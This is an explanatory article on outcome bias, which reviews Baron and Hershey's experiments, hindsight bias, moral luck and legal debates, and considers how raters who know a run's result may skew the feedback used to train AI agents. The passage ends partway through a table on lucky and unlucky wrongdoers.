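# Outcome bias: how knowing the result changes the rating of a decision, and what this does to feedback for AI agents

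## What it means to judge a decision by its result

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision as better when it turned out well than when it turned out badly, even when the result gives no further information about how good the decision was. The French philosopher Antoine Arnauld complained in 1662 that people blame someone who acted as wisely as circumstances allowed for harm that happened by chance. Psychological research on the bias largely began with *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), which used short stories about surgery and gambling. The bias now also matters for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. Developers train agents partly on ratings of their finished work, and the raters usually know how the work turned out.

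### A late parcel

An AI agent has to send a parcel, and two couriers charge the same price. The agent knows that one delivers on time in 95% of cases and the other in 70%. It picks the first courier, and the parcel arrives late.

The choice was still a good one. Out of a thousand such parcels, the first courier would deliver about 50 late and the second about 300, and nobody could tell in advance that this parcel would be among the 50. Decision quality here means how good a choice was given the options, probabilities and values that the decider could know at the time. The definition includes values because they can change which choice is better. If the second courier cost a tenth as much and the parcel held nothing urgent, the second courier might be the better choice, whether or not the parcel then arrived on time.

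People who study decisions regard it as elementary that the quality of an outcome does not measure the quality of the decision before it. Ward Edwards, whom Baron and Hershey quote, wrote that a decision is a bet and must be judged by its stakes and odds. Ronald Howard, an engineer who helped found the field of decision analysis in the 1960s, also separates decisions from outcomes in Stanford Engineering's *Stanford Professor Ron Howard shares honors for pioneering ‘decision analysis’*. Poker players have a disparaging word, "resulting", for judging a play by how the hand ended. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide that draws on the experience of transport officials, uses the same word and explains that the correct play is the one most likely to win, even if its chance is only 51%, so a player can be right every time and still lose almost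 half the hands.

Outside card games, the odds are rarely so clear. The same guide mentions companies that judge a hiring decision by how well the new employee performs. The manager has no exact odds for each candidate. To judge the decision on its merits, a reviewer has to reconstruct what the manager could have known, which is much harder than checking how the employee did.

### Outcome effect, outcome bias and hindsight bias

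Suppose one group of raters learns that the parcel was late, another learns that it came on time, and the first group rates the agent's choice lower. That difference is an outcome effect, which means any change in a decision's rating that comes from knowing its result, whether or not the change is justified. Mertins, Salbador and Long (2013) use the term this broadly in *The outcome effect*, a review of accounting research, much of it on how superiors evaluate performance. They leave open how much of the effect is an undesirable bias, and ask whether researchers need to settle that before studying the effect.

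Outcome bias is the part of the outcome effect that remains when the result gives the rater no further information about the quality of the decision. To demonstrate the bias, a study must therefore first show that the result was uninformative, which is most of the difficulty.

Once people know a result, they tend to overestimate how probable it was beforehand, which is called hindsight bias. Fischhoff established the idea through the experiments in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). He gave students short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a British campaign in Nepal in 1814, and told some of them which of four possible endings had occurred. In all 24 comparisons, students who had heard an ending gave it a higher probability than students who had heard none, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Another group, told to answer as if they did not know the ending, still gave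 estimates that were 9.2 points too high.

Attempts to repeat this have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success was a 2021 study by Chen and colleagues, with 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The failures are from 2024 and 2025.

Hindsight bias and outcome bias can both lead a rater to give the courier choice a low mark. A rater with hindsight bias sees the late parcel and comes to believe that the first courier was riskier than its record suggested, with perhaps a 15% chance of lateness when the true figure was 5%. Given that mistaken belief, a lower mark makes sense. A rater with outcome bias accepts the 5% figure and marks the choice down anyway. Reminding raters of the true odds might help with hindsight bias, but it can't help with outcome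 bias, because raters with outcome bias already have the odds right.

Baron and Hershey draw this as two arrows from the result to the rating, one direct and one through the rater's estimate of the probability. Both effects can operate at once, and together they may distort a rating more than either would alone. In the courier case, though, hindsight bias would probably not reverse the verdict by itself. The rater's estimate of the chance of lateness would have to rise from 5% to above 30% before the other courier looked better. The largest average rise that Fischhoff found for any ending was 23.4 points, which would take the estimate to about 28%, and his students had no delivery record to hold their estimates down. But a rater who thinks the choice was close may well rate it lower than one who thinks it was obvious, so even a modest shift in belief can matter on a graded scale.

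### What the decider knew and what the rater knows

Baron and Hershey sort the relevant information by who has it, in order to separate a biased use of the result from a sensible one. Actor information is what only the decider knew when deciding, judge information is what only the rater knows when rating, and joint information is what both know. The result is normally judge information, since the rater knows it and the decider could not have known it.

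In the courier case above, the on-time rates are joint information and there is no actor information. If the rater instead knows only that one courier is on time 95% of the time and the other 70%, while the agent knows which is which, then the identity of the better courier is actor information and a late parcel is evidence of a bad pick. For a rater who began by thinking a good pick and a bad pick equally likely, a late delivery should raise the probability of a bad pick from 50% to about 86%, because lateness is six times as common with the worse courier. An on-time delivery is much weaker evidence and raises the probability of a good pick only to about 58%. A rater who marks the agent down for a late parcel is therefore drawing an ordinary inference. Baron and Hershey accept such inferences, writing that people who know only that a space shuttle has crashed can reasonably suspect a bad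 decision somewhere.

They also acknowledge that a result can be evidence about the odds of similar choices in future. Someone drawing cards from a deck of unknown make-up learns about the deck from each draw, which isn't true of an ordinary deck if each card is put back. If the first courier's 95% came from only twenty deliveries, nineteen of them on time, one more late parcel lowers its record to about 90%. The agent should take that into account next time, but it doesn't make the earlier choice any worse.

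In a clean test of outcome bias, the rater must know everything the decider knew, so the experimenter gives the rater every probability the decider had, adds the result, and asks how good the decision was. If the rating still changes with the result, the rater cannot be making a justified guess about what the decider knew. Baron and Hershey set up their experiments this way and found that ratings did change with the result.

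By their account, most earlier studies did not meet this condition. In one from 1981, nurses read about a colleague who had left a bed rail down, and judged the colleague more harshly when the patient fell out of bed. But the fall could have hinted that the patient was, for instance, drowsy or restless, which the colleague would have seen. Another problem was that the nurses were asked how *responsible* the colleague was. People can hold someone more responsible for a worse injury without thinking the decision was any worse, so researchers need to ask about the quality of the decision itself.

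Raters may not believe an experimenter who tells them they know everything the decider knew. Baron and Hershey concede that this may have happened in their own experiments, but they argue that a judgement based on groundless disbelief is still biased. That seems fair, though it means the bias is partly a matter of whether raters trust the experimenter.

### How ratings train an AI agent

Developers often cannot write down a formula for good behaviour. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this as the reason for the method in its title, which uses people's preferences in place of a formula.

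Raters of AI agents judge a trajectory, the full record of an agent's run. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for judging agents that operate computers and phones, defines a trajectory as a task instruction followed by a sequence of steps, each with a screenshot, the agent's thought and its action. In the parcel example, the trajectory would include the request to send the parcel, the page with the two couriers' records, the agent's reasoning, the click that books the first courier and, if the record runs long enough, a tracking page that shows the delay.

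A rater then either scores a trajectory on a scale or chooses between two trajectories. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a household robot whose owner might score its cleaning from 1 to 5 or say that it handled the duster better than last time. For language models, raters usually compare pairs. Feedback can cover a single action, a longer segment or the whole episode.

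Developers use the ratings to fit a reward model, a second model meant to give higher scores to the behaviour that raters preferred. It can then score new runs that no person has looked at. In the last stage, the agent attempts tasks, the reward model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more probable and low-scoring behaviour less so. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats fitting the reward model and training against it as the two critical components of the method. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train on the preferences directly. In both versions, a consistent habit among the raters can end up in the agent's behaviour.

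The rater can also be a language model. Human reading of long trajectories is expensive, and *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), another benchmark for computer-using agents, cites this cost as the reason many projects now use language models as judges. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), for example, three model judges score each trajectory. The researchers rank the trajectories by median score and pair a strong one with a weaker one to form a preference. Two people then check a sample of the pairs.

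### Where the result comes in

Raters usually see the result because they read the run after it has finished. In OSReward, three annotators independently read every screenshot, thought and action before they decide whether the agent succeeded, which they could hardly judge without seeing the result. Only successful runs then receive scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 for how well the actions matched the user's intent and for how few steps the agent wasted. Failed runs receive labels for the errors that caused the failure. This scheme has no obvious place for a run in which the agent chose well but failed through bad luck.

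Sun and colleagues guard against some kinds of luck. They discard runs spoiled by a network fault or a frozen machine, so that a failure reflects the agent's performance. They also fail an agent that gives a correct answer without having obtained or checked it in the environment, so a lucky guess doesn't pass. Neither rule covers the late parcel, because nothing broke and the agent checked everything it could.

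Rating each step separately doesn't necessarily hide the result from the judge. *OSWorld-Pro* criticizes the older OSWorld benchmark for checking only the final state, not how the agent reached it, and calls for judging individual steps. But its model judges receive the entire trajectory in a single request, so a judge assessing the third step also has the last one in its input.

The alternative is to cut the record short, so that the rater sees the run only up to the booking and gives a foresight rating. A rater who has also seen the tracking page gives a hindsight rating. The difference could matter a good deal when raters compare pairs of runs. Suppose the agent books a courier with a 95% on-time rate in one run and the parcel is late, while in another it books a courier with a 70% rate and the parcel is on time. A foresight rater should prefer the first run, but a hindsight rater may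 prefer the second, and that preference, taken alone, would push training towards the worse courier.

### Two disputes

Researchers disagree about whether it is an error to use the result at all. Edwards and Howard say it should play no part in judging a decision. Some reply that raters seldom know everything the decider knew, so the result is often the best evidence they have. Others reply that results deserve some weight in their own right. Even Hershey and Baron argued in 1992 that other people's research on judgement by outcomes had failed to establish a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, answered that their criticism rested on a probabilistic form of affirming the consequent (reasoning from "if A, then B" and B to A), and that judging by outcomes is worth studying whether or not it is a bias.

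The other dispute is a practical one about whether raters of AI agents should see how a run turned out. Some researchers want raters to wait for the consequences, or at least for a good forecast of them, before judging. Others want raters to judge the agent's decisions based only on what it knew when it acted.

Settling the first dispute does not settle the second. Someone could be convinced that outcome bias is an error and still want raters to see the tracking page, because the agent may have had information that the rater lacks. In principle, there should be very little of this actor information, since a trajectory contains everything the agent saw. In practice, a person who reads a hundred screenshots will miss some of what was on them, and the trajectory doesn't include what the agent learned about couriers in its earlier training.

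## The view that knowing the result distorts the judgement

### A decision as a bet

Edwards compares a decision to a bet because the decider has to commit before knowing what will happen. A reviewer who brings in the result is therefore no longer judging the decision. Baron and Hershey similarly argue that an adviser could not have told the decider beforehand how things would turn out, so knowing the result cannot improve that decision unless the decider is clairvoyant.

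*Would You Know a Good Decision if You Saw One?*, from the Society of Petroleum Engineers, defines a good decision as one that is logically consistent with the decider's beliefs, alternatives and preferences. Taken literally, this means an oil company could make a good decision to drill a well because of foolish beliefs about geology, so long as it acted consistently on them. The National Academies guide has a stricter definition, under which deciders should also gather information and make their beliefs as accurate as they can. Neither definition refers to the outcome.

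McNamee and Celona (2008), in *Decision Analysis for the Professional*, conclude that punishing someone for a good decision that turned out badly is as illogical as rewarding someone who chose badly and got lucky. They complain of corporate "witch hunts" after unfortunate results. They make an exception for routine decisions, many of which involve so little uncertainty that a bad result usually does point to a bad decision. For example, if a clerk adds up a column of figures and gets the wrong total, there is no need to consider bad luck.

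All of this concerns how people should judge decisions. Baron and Hershey ran five experiments to find out whether people outside the profession judge them that way.

### Experiment 1: the bypass operation

Twenty undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions. In the first, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of the people who have the operation die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in another the man dies.

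The students rated the decision from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite would be inexcusable) through 0 (the decision and its opposite are equally good) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The instructions reminded them to judge the thinking behind the decision. Baron and Hershey chose the 8% figure because a pilot study suggested it would make the choice look difficult. The numbers lean towards operating. If 70 is the life expectancy of those who survive surgery, the operation offers an average of 13.8 years (92% of 15), against 10 years in pain without it. The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although his death changes neither figure.

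Each student saw both versions of every case, spaced as far apart in the questionnaire as possible. The average ratings for the seven matched pairs were:

| Decision | Decider | After success | After failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart surgery | Physician | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Heart surgery | Patient | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Liver surgery | Physician | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| Liver surgery | Patient | 1.05 | 0.35 |
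| Ordering a worthless test for a foot infection | Physician | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| Choosing test 1 over test 2, which then indicates disease A | Physician | −0.07 | −1.30 |
| Choosing test 1 over test 2, which then indicates disease B | Physician | −0.22 | −1.35 |

Across all seven pairs, students rated the successful version 0.70 points higher on average on the seven-point scale. They rated the successful version higher in 44.3% of individual comparisons and the failed version higher in 9.3%. In the other 46.4% they gave both versions the same rating, and they said this was often because they remembered and repeated their earlier answer.

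The last two rows are the most informative because the correct rating is known. A patient is equally likely to have disease A or disease B. Test 1 correctly identifies 92% of A cases and 80% of B cases, and test 2 identifies 86% and 98%. Surgery always cures A but cures B only a third of the time. Both tests therefore lead to a cure for the same share of patients, about 59%, so the correct rating for choosing test 1 is zero. The students rated that choice close to zero after a success and more than a point lower after a failure.

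The students might have suspected that physicians knew more than the story mentioned, which would have made the result informative, so in some cases the patient made the decision instead. The effect persisted in these cases but was smaller, at 0.48 points.

Baron and Hershey also asked the last eight students whether they should have taken results into account. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the results still had a significant effect on the seven students' ratings. Four of the eight denied using the results at all, yet their ratings favoured the successes by 0.29, 0.43, 0.71 and 1.43 points. With so few students these figures are only suggestive, but they are a reason not to rely on raters' own reports that they ignored a result.

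### Experiment 2: whether results direct attention

When a patient dies in surgery, the risk of death stands out as an argument against having operated. A rater who then tries to judge the original decision may still give this argument more weight than they would have before knowing the result. Fischhoff had seen something similar in his work on hindsight, where the ending students learned affected which facts in the story they considered relevant.

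To test the idea, Baron and Hershey gave 41 students the same surgery cases. The students rated each decision on a finer scale, from −30 to 30, and then rated the importance of four arguments from 0 (irrelevant) to 30 (decisive). One argument was that surgery might kill the patient, which would be worse than living ten more years. Another was that it might succeed, which would be better. The researchers subtracted the total rating of the arguments against the decision from the total for those in favour. If results direct attention, this score should be higher after a success than after a failure.

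It did so when a physician had chosen the surgery, but not when the patient had. The outcome bias was nearly the same size in both cases, at 4.97 points for physicians and 4.15 for patients, so attention to certain arguments cannot be the whole explanation. Baron and Hershey say that they cannot account for the difference. Even where the effect appeared, the students rated the arguments after the decision, so some may have marked the decision down first and then rated the risks as more important to justify the mark.

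The experiment also included a new problem about an X-ray. A woman has a 5% chance of cancer, and she and her physician have agreed to start treatment at once only if the chance reaches 20%. The X-ray detects 80% of cancers but also gives a false alarm for 20% of healthy patients. Among a thousand such women, it would flag 40 of the 50 with cancer and 190 of the 950 without it, so a positive result would raise the chance of cancer only to about 17%. The right decision is not to take the X-ray, because even a positive result would not justify treatment.

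| Physician's decision | Woman has no cancer | Woman has cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the X-ray, which is negative | 16.8 | 11.2 |
| Takes no X-ray | −1.0 | −9.3 |

Knowing the result changed these ratings by 5.6 and 8.3 points. (Baron and Hershey report an average of 3.50 for the X-ray cases, about half of what their table implies.) But the students' mistaken belief in the X-ray changed the ratings by about 18 to 20 points. Hiding the result from these raters would have removed only the smaller error.

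### Experiment 3: gambles on a fair wheel

Real medical decisions are rarely as clear-cut as these stories, so students may have doubted that they had all the facts. The third experiment therefore used gambles. Forty students read about choices between sums of money in which a fair roulette wheel settled every chance event, so the decider could have no private knowledge. In one story, a 25-year-old man receives a prize for visiting some holiday cottages and must choose between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300.

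The setting also allowed a question that is usually impossible in medicine, where nobody knows how the other treatment would have gone. The man learns what the wheel would have paid even if he takes the certain $200. Here are the average ratings for all four pairs of options, on the scale from −30 to 30:

| Riskier option | Safer option | Took the risk and won | Took the risk and lost | Played safe, and the risk would have lost | Played safe, and the risk would have won |
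|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of $300 | $200 for certain | 7.5 | −6.5 | 15.1 | 9.3 |
| 20% chance of $300 | 25% chance of $200 | 12.6 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 4.5 |
| 50% chance of $200 | $100 for certain | 3.0 | −8.9 | 18.1 | 12.4 |
| 10% chance of $200 | $20 for certain | 2.1 | −4.2 | 14.6 | 8.7 |

Winning raised the rating of a risky choice by 9.91 points on average. In the first row, the gamble is worth $240 on average, $40 more than the safe option, and a person could reasonably choose either. Students rated a man's choice to gamble as mildly right if he won and mildly wrong if he lost.

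More strangely, the last two columns show that students thought less of a man's choice to take the certain $200 if the wheel would have paid him $300, although he got $200 whatever the wheel did. This effect averaged 5.03 points across the four gambles. In the parcel case, a rater might likewise mark the agent down for a punctual delivery after learning that the other courier would have arrived a day sooner. Baron and Hershey took the idea from regret theory, in which people compare what they get with what the rejected option would have brought them. Someone who didn't buy a stock may feel clever when its price falls, and a similar feeling seems to affect ratings of other people's choices.

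These gambles are also evidence against the idea that the students were guessing at what the decider knew. If that guess produced the effect, the effect should have been smaller with a fair wheel, because nobody can know where it will stop. Instead, it was about twice as large as for the operations on the same 60-point scale, though the comparison is rough because the students and stories were different. The evidence on attention was again mixed. The balance of arguments shifted with the prize the man won, but not detectably with the one he had passed up.

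### Experiment 4: raters who reject the use of results

In everyday speech, "a bad decision" can mean one that ended badly. Some students might have understood the question that way, and their answers would then have been correct. In the fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey therefore asked 29 students at the end whether results should count, and why. They used a student's ratings of decisions only if the student had said no. They excluded four further students completely for saying that results should count for both the decision and the physician's competence.

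The students also rated the physician's competence, from 0 for the least competent physician in the United States to 100 for the most competent. They had to imagine that future patients would use the scores to choose a physician. A result could easily be real evidence of competence, because a death might reflect clumsy surgery. Students in a pilot study had mentioned surgical skill as a reason to consider the result. The instructions for the main experiment ruled out this inference. The physician who made the decision never performed the operation, had no say in who did, and knew nothing relevant that the students didn't.

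The effect was smaller than before but still present. Good results raised the ratings of decisions by 2.90 points on the 60-point scale and the ratings of competence by 3.41 points out of 100. Students who showed a larger effect on one measure tended to show a larger effect on the other, with a correlation of 0.85. In the decision ratings, they favoured the better result in 31.0% of comparisons and the worse one in 12.6%, so well over half the comparisons were ties. (The printed figure for ties is 43.7%, but that is the sum of the other two, and the correct figure should be 56.3%.)

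This is the most careful of the medical experiments, but its results are the weakest. The result for competence depends heavily on a single pair of cases, in which two hospital studies gave different risks for heart surgery, 4% and 12%. In that pair, the average competence rating was 77.8 after a success and 66.2 after a death. Across the other five pairs, the average difference was under 2 points, and in one of them it was slightly in the opposite direction. Both effects are statistically significant, though not by much.

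The experiment shows fairly well that the bias isn't just a disagreement over what the question means. These students had said in writing that the result should not count, but many admitted that it had influenced them anyway. Most of those said they had not thought about the matter until they reached the questions at the end.

### Experiment 5: letting another student choose

People who rate the same operation twice, once when the patient lives and once when the patient dies, may conclude that the experimenter wants the result to affect their ratings. In the last experiment, each person therefore saw only one result. The participants were 111 students in Baron's class on thinking and decision making.

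The participants imagined that another student was choosing gambles for both of them. They first said whether they would let this student go on choosing if they were paid $5 to agree, then $3, and so on down to having to pay $5 themselves. The number of times they said yes measured their trust. Then they learned how the other student had chosen.

For each draw, the other student chose one of two decks of cards. The student and the participant each got $20 if the card drawn was red and nothing if it was black. One deck had 26 red and 26 black cards, and the other was a "mystery deck" of unknown make-up. The student switched decks after the first draw, and either won both times or lost both times. The participants then answered the questions about trust again.

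| First deck and result | More willing | Less willing | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mystery deck, won twice | 13 | 1 | 15 |
| Mystery deck, lost twice | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| Ordinary deck, won twice | 5 | 0 | 22 |
| Ordinary deck, lost twice | 2 | 8 | 16 |

About 60% did not change their answers. Among those who did, nearly all trusted a winner more and most trusted a loser less.

In the first two rows, participants preferred the student who had won, although the student who had lost made the better second choice. Both students had drawn from the mystery deck and then switched to the ordinary one, which offered an even chance. For someone who began by thinking every proportion of red cards equally likely, drawing a red card from the mystery deck raises the chance of another red from one half to two thirds, and drawing a black card lowers it to one third. (The drawn card goes back into the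 deck.) By switching, the winner therefore gave up a two-thirds chance for an even one, while the loser went from a one-third chance to an even one.

The participants could have found a valid reason for the opposite judgement, so the result was not all they had to go on. But the reason takes some thought to find, and only a few mentioned that one could learn from the mystery deck. The experiment therefore shows that a result can outweigh a subtle sign of a decision's quality, but not whether it would outweigh an obvious one.

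The participants rarely mentioned the results in their explanations. Many wrote that everything was luck and that they couldn't judge. Others, especially those whose partner had lost, criticized the partner for touching the mystery deck at all, a criticism that would have applied equally to a winner. Of those whose trust changed in line with the result, only one gave the result as a reason: "She still beat the odds."

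### Why raters might do this

Baron and Hershey think the main cause is a good rule of thumb applied too widely. People may learn to treat a bad result as a sign of a bad decision, perhaps from seeing others punished for unlucky results. The habit may become so strong that they follow it even when they already have all the facts. Some students defended the rule explicitly, writing that the result indicates how well someone decided. The explanation fits all five experiments, though none tests it directly. A direct test might compare people whose work has taught them to rely on results with people whose work has taught them not to.

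The second proposed cause is that a bad result may remind a rater of arguments against the decision, such as that the decider could have looked for other options or collected more information. The second and third experiments supported this explanation only in part. Such criticism is sometimes fair, but it is just as fair after a good result, when people are less likely to think of it.

The third possible cause is a belief that luck belongs to a person, as skill does. The psychologist Ellen Langer found in 1975 that people were less willing to sell a lottery ticket if they had picked the number themselves. Baron and Hershey suggest that people may credit some deciders with a kind of clairvoyance. One of the students who thought results should count wrote that a good result "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions." If luck does belong to a person, it makes sense to let a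 lucky student keep choosing cards. The experiments did not test this cause either, and the evidence for it is a few comments.

Other students gave reasons that fit none of the three. Some felt that people can't help considering the result and concluded that doing so must be acceptable, which Baron and Hershey regard as a fallacy. Others insisted that the result matters most when a life is at stake. These students may have had a different view of what an evaluation is for, and calling their answer a mistake assumes that the analysts' definition of a good decision is right.

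Baron and Hershey consider the overextended rule fairly harmless in ordinary life but more worrying in malpractice suits and elections, where judging someone's decisions has serious consequences. They doubt that understanding the bias is enough to remove it, and suggest reviewing a bad result from the decision-maker's point of view at the time.

### Limits of the experiments

The five samples were small (20, 41, 40, 29 and 111 people, all students), which leaves the size of the effect very uncertain. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, recalculated the effect for the original bypass cases as Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by their standard deviation. When the physician decided, d was 0.53, but the data were consistent with anything from 0.06 to 0.99. When the patient decided, d was 0.21, with a range from −0.23 to 0.66,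 so that pair of cases alone could not rule out an effect of zero. The 1988 case for the bias rests much more on the same pattern appearing across many cases and several measures than on any single comparison.

In the first four experiments, each student rated both versions of a case, which could have distorted the effect in either direction. Students who repeated a remembered answer made it smaller, but those who noticed that only the result had changed may have taken this as a hint and made it larger. The fifth experiment avoided this problem, but it measured trust in a partner at cards, not the quality of a medical decision. Aiyer and colleagues have since repeated the bypass case with 692 adults who each saw only one version, and found the effect again.

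They also point out that no group in either study rated the bypass decision without learning a result. The same is true of the other four experiments. The ratings therefore show a gap between success and failure, but not whether success raises a rating, failure lowers it, or both. This matters for correcting the bias, because adjusting only the ratings of failures would be wrong if successes were inflated too. When students rated the choice between the two equally good tests, they came close to the correct rating of zero after a success and fell well below it after a failure, which suggests that the gap comes mainly from failure lowering ratings. But the X-ray problem shows that students could be far from the correct answer for reasons unrelated to the result, so they may not have answered zero without knowing how the surgery went.

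## The view that results are a fair guide or deserve to count

One defence of judging by results is that they are often good evidence about the decision when the rater doesn't know everything the decider knew. Baron and Hershey gave their students all of that information, but a manager reviewing an employee's work or a jury in a negligence case rarely has it. Another defence is that people who cause harm deserve more blame or punishment than people who took the same risk and caused no harm, even if the rater knows exactly what each of them was thinking.

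### What one failure is worth

Suppose half the decisions in a certain job are careful and half are careless. Careful decisions fail 10% of the time and careless ones 30%. Out of 1,000 decisions, the 500 careful ones lead to 50 failures and the 500 careless ones to 150. So if a rater learns only that a decision failed, the chance that it was careful is 50 out of 200, or 25%. Of the 800 decisions that succeed, 450, or about 56%, are careful.

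Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same figures:

P(careful, given a failure) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.25

P(careful, given a success) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.56

A failure lowers the probability that the decision was careful by 25 points, while a success raises it by only about 6, because failures are rarer and so more informative. If the rater would give a careful decision 8 out of 10 and a careless one 4, the fair rating is 6 before the result is known, 5 after a failure and 6.25 after a success. A gap of 1.25 points between successes and failures is therefore reasonable here, but a gap of three points would be too large even for a rater who knew nothing else about the decision.

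One result is still weak evidence. A rater who condemned every failure would be wrong about a quarter of them and would miss the 350 of the 500 careless decisions that succeeded. A longer record is stronger evidence if the person is consistently careful or consistently careless. One failure in ten decisions raises the chance that the person is careful to 76%, and three failures in ten lower it to 18%.

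The rater may also know something about the decision itself. The table shows how the result should then change the probability that the decision was careful:

| Before the result | After a failure | After a success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 56% |
| 80% | 57% | 84% |
| 95% | 86% | 96% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

A rater who is 80% sure that a decision was careful should still lower that estimate by 23 points after a failure, almost as much as a rater who had no idea. So even fairly good information about a decision doesn't make the result irrelevant. In the last row, however, the rater should not update at all, because all careful decisions have the same 10% chance of failing, and only luck separates those that failed from those that succeeded.

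A rater who has all the facts can still misjudge what they imply. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *Hindsight bias is not a bias* (2019) that a result can also be evidence about what the facts implied. If a rater thought an accident unlikely and it then happened, the estimate was more likely too low than too high. This is a good reason to be humble about estimates of messy risks, but it hardly applies to the roulette wheel in Baron and Hershey's gambles, where the rater didn't have to estimate the odds.

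### The unarmed driver

American courts disagree about whether juries should consider this kind of evidence. In *Sherrod v. Berry*, a police officer approached a car whose passenger fitted the description of a man who had just robbed a nearby store. The driver reached into his coat, and the officer shot him dead. The driver turned out to be unarmed. In 1988 the majority of a federal appeals court held that this was irrelevant to whether the officer had acted reasonably, because he could not have known it when he fired.

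*Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that courts should consider results more often than they do. It uses a likelihood ratio to measure how strongly a result indicates a bad decision. This ratio is the probability of the result if the decision was bad, divided by its probability if the decision was acceptable. A result with a ratio of 1 is not evidence either way. In the example of careful and careless deciders, the ratio for a failure is 30% to 10%, or 3.

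In the shooting case, the officer said that the driver had moved quickly, as if to reach for a weapon, but other witnesses disputed this. The dissenting judges thought the absence of a weapon could help a jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer. This seems right, because a man reaching for a gun is more likely to move that way than a man without one, so the lack of a gun counts somewhat against the officer's account. But if a camera had recorded the scene from where the officer stood, the jury could have judged the movement directly, and the absence of a weapon would have added very little.

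Baron and Hershey think that inferring the quality of a decision from its result is most helpful when the decider had a lot of information that the rater lacks, especially if the decider has a motive to mislead the rater, as an officer defending a lawsuit does.

A result can also be evidence of a risk without showing that the decision was bad. Suppose a toaster explodes and the jury doesn't know how dangerous that manufacturer's toasters were. If the manufacturer did know, the explosion suggests that the risk it knew about was high. If nobody knew, the explosion is still evidence that the toasters were dangerous, but it counts against the decision to sell them only if the manufacturer should have found out.

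It may still be right to keep the result from a jury. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence. If jurors treat a likelihood ratio of 3 as though it were 30, they may reach better verdicts without the evidence. *Hindsight Evidence* treats the question as a case-by-case balance between how much the jury can learn from the result and how badly the jury is likely to misuse it.

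Similar reasoning helps with Lipshitz's dispute with Hershey and Baron, who returned to the subject in 1995. Lipshitz accused them of a fallacy, which would be roughly that since bad decisions tend to fail, a decision that failed was probably bad. That conclusion does not follow. If only one decider in ten were careless, and careless deciders failed three times as often as careful ones, there would still be a 75% chance that a failed decision had been careful.

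If careless decisions fail more often than careful ones, a failure makes it more likely that the decision was careless. The defence of judging by results depends only on this claim, as does Hershey and Baron's criticism of other studies.

### Moral luck

Sally and John both drive home after drinking too much. A child stumbles in front of Sally's car and is killed, while John gets home without incident. Philosophers have generally assumed that people judge Sally more harshly. Yet people also tend to accept that a person is responsible only for what they can control, and Sally had no more control over the child than John would have had in her place.

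Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams made this conflict famous in the 1970s as the problem of moral luck. Williams thought that if people do judge such drivers differently, this "cannot leave the concept of morality where it was."

Bayes' rule does not resolve the problem. We already know from the story that both drivers drank the same amount, so we learn nothing more about Sally's decision to drive from the child's death. Anyone who still thinks she deserves worse treatment must believe that the death matters in itself, or that treating her worse would do some good.

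### Punishment as a lesson

The psychologists Justin Martin and Fiery Cushman argue in *The adaptive logic of moral luck* (2015) that punishing people for accidents can do some good. They say punishment serves partly to teach people not to cause harm, and a penalty can do this even when the person meant no harm. Someone punished for an accident has a reason to take more care next time.

Punishing failures can encourage care even if the punisher never observes it. Suppose the careful and careless deciders lose 10 points for each failure. The careless ones then lose 3 points per decision on average and the careful ones lose 1, so a careless decider who becomes careful loses 2 fewer points per decision.

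Punishing by result also punishes careful deciders who have bad luck. A punisher who can see how people decide could instead deduct 2 points for each careless decision and nothing for failures, which gives the same incentive to be careful without punishing bad luck. The teaching argument is therefore strongest when the punisher can't observe the decision, which is also when a result is most useful as evidence. Even when the punisher sees everything, punishing by result has the advantage that the punisher doesn't need to know the best precautions. A decider who is punished for accidents may discover precautions that the punisher never thought of.

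Baron and Hershey also concede that it generally makes sense to punish people more severely for more severe consequences, partly because the severity is a clue to how negligent they were. Even when the punisher knows what the person knew, a general rule may set a clearer precedent for others. They compare this to the utilitarian case for punishing the innocent. The comparison suggests why the argument can become uncomfortable, since a penalty may be a useful example to others even if the person punished decided well.

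### Comparing the lucky and the unlucky

Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck* (2019), tested whether people judge lucky and unlucky wrongdoers differently when they compare them directly. In their main story, two mothers, Anna and Beth, each leave a two-year-old son standing beside a bath for five minutes while they answer the phone. Anna's son drowns, and Beth's is still standing where she left him when she returns.

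Of 196 American adults, some read only about Anna and the others only about Beth. Those who read about Anna thought that leaving the child was more wrong, with a Cohen's d of 0.44. The difference was 0.39 for blame and 0.79 for punishment. Another 95 people read about both mothers and rated each of them. The researchers later repeated this with 320 people and a story about a toymaker who uses paint without testing it for lead. In one version three children die, and in the other the paint is harmless. Most people who saw both versions gave the lucky and unlucky person identical ratings:

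| Story | Wrongness | Blame | Permissibility | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother and bath | 89% | 87% | 96% | 64% |
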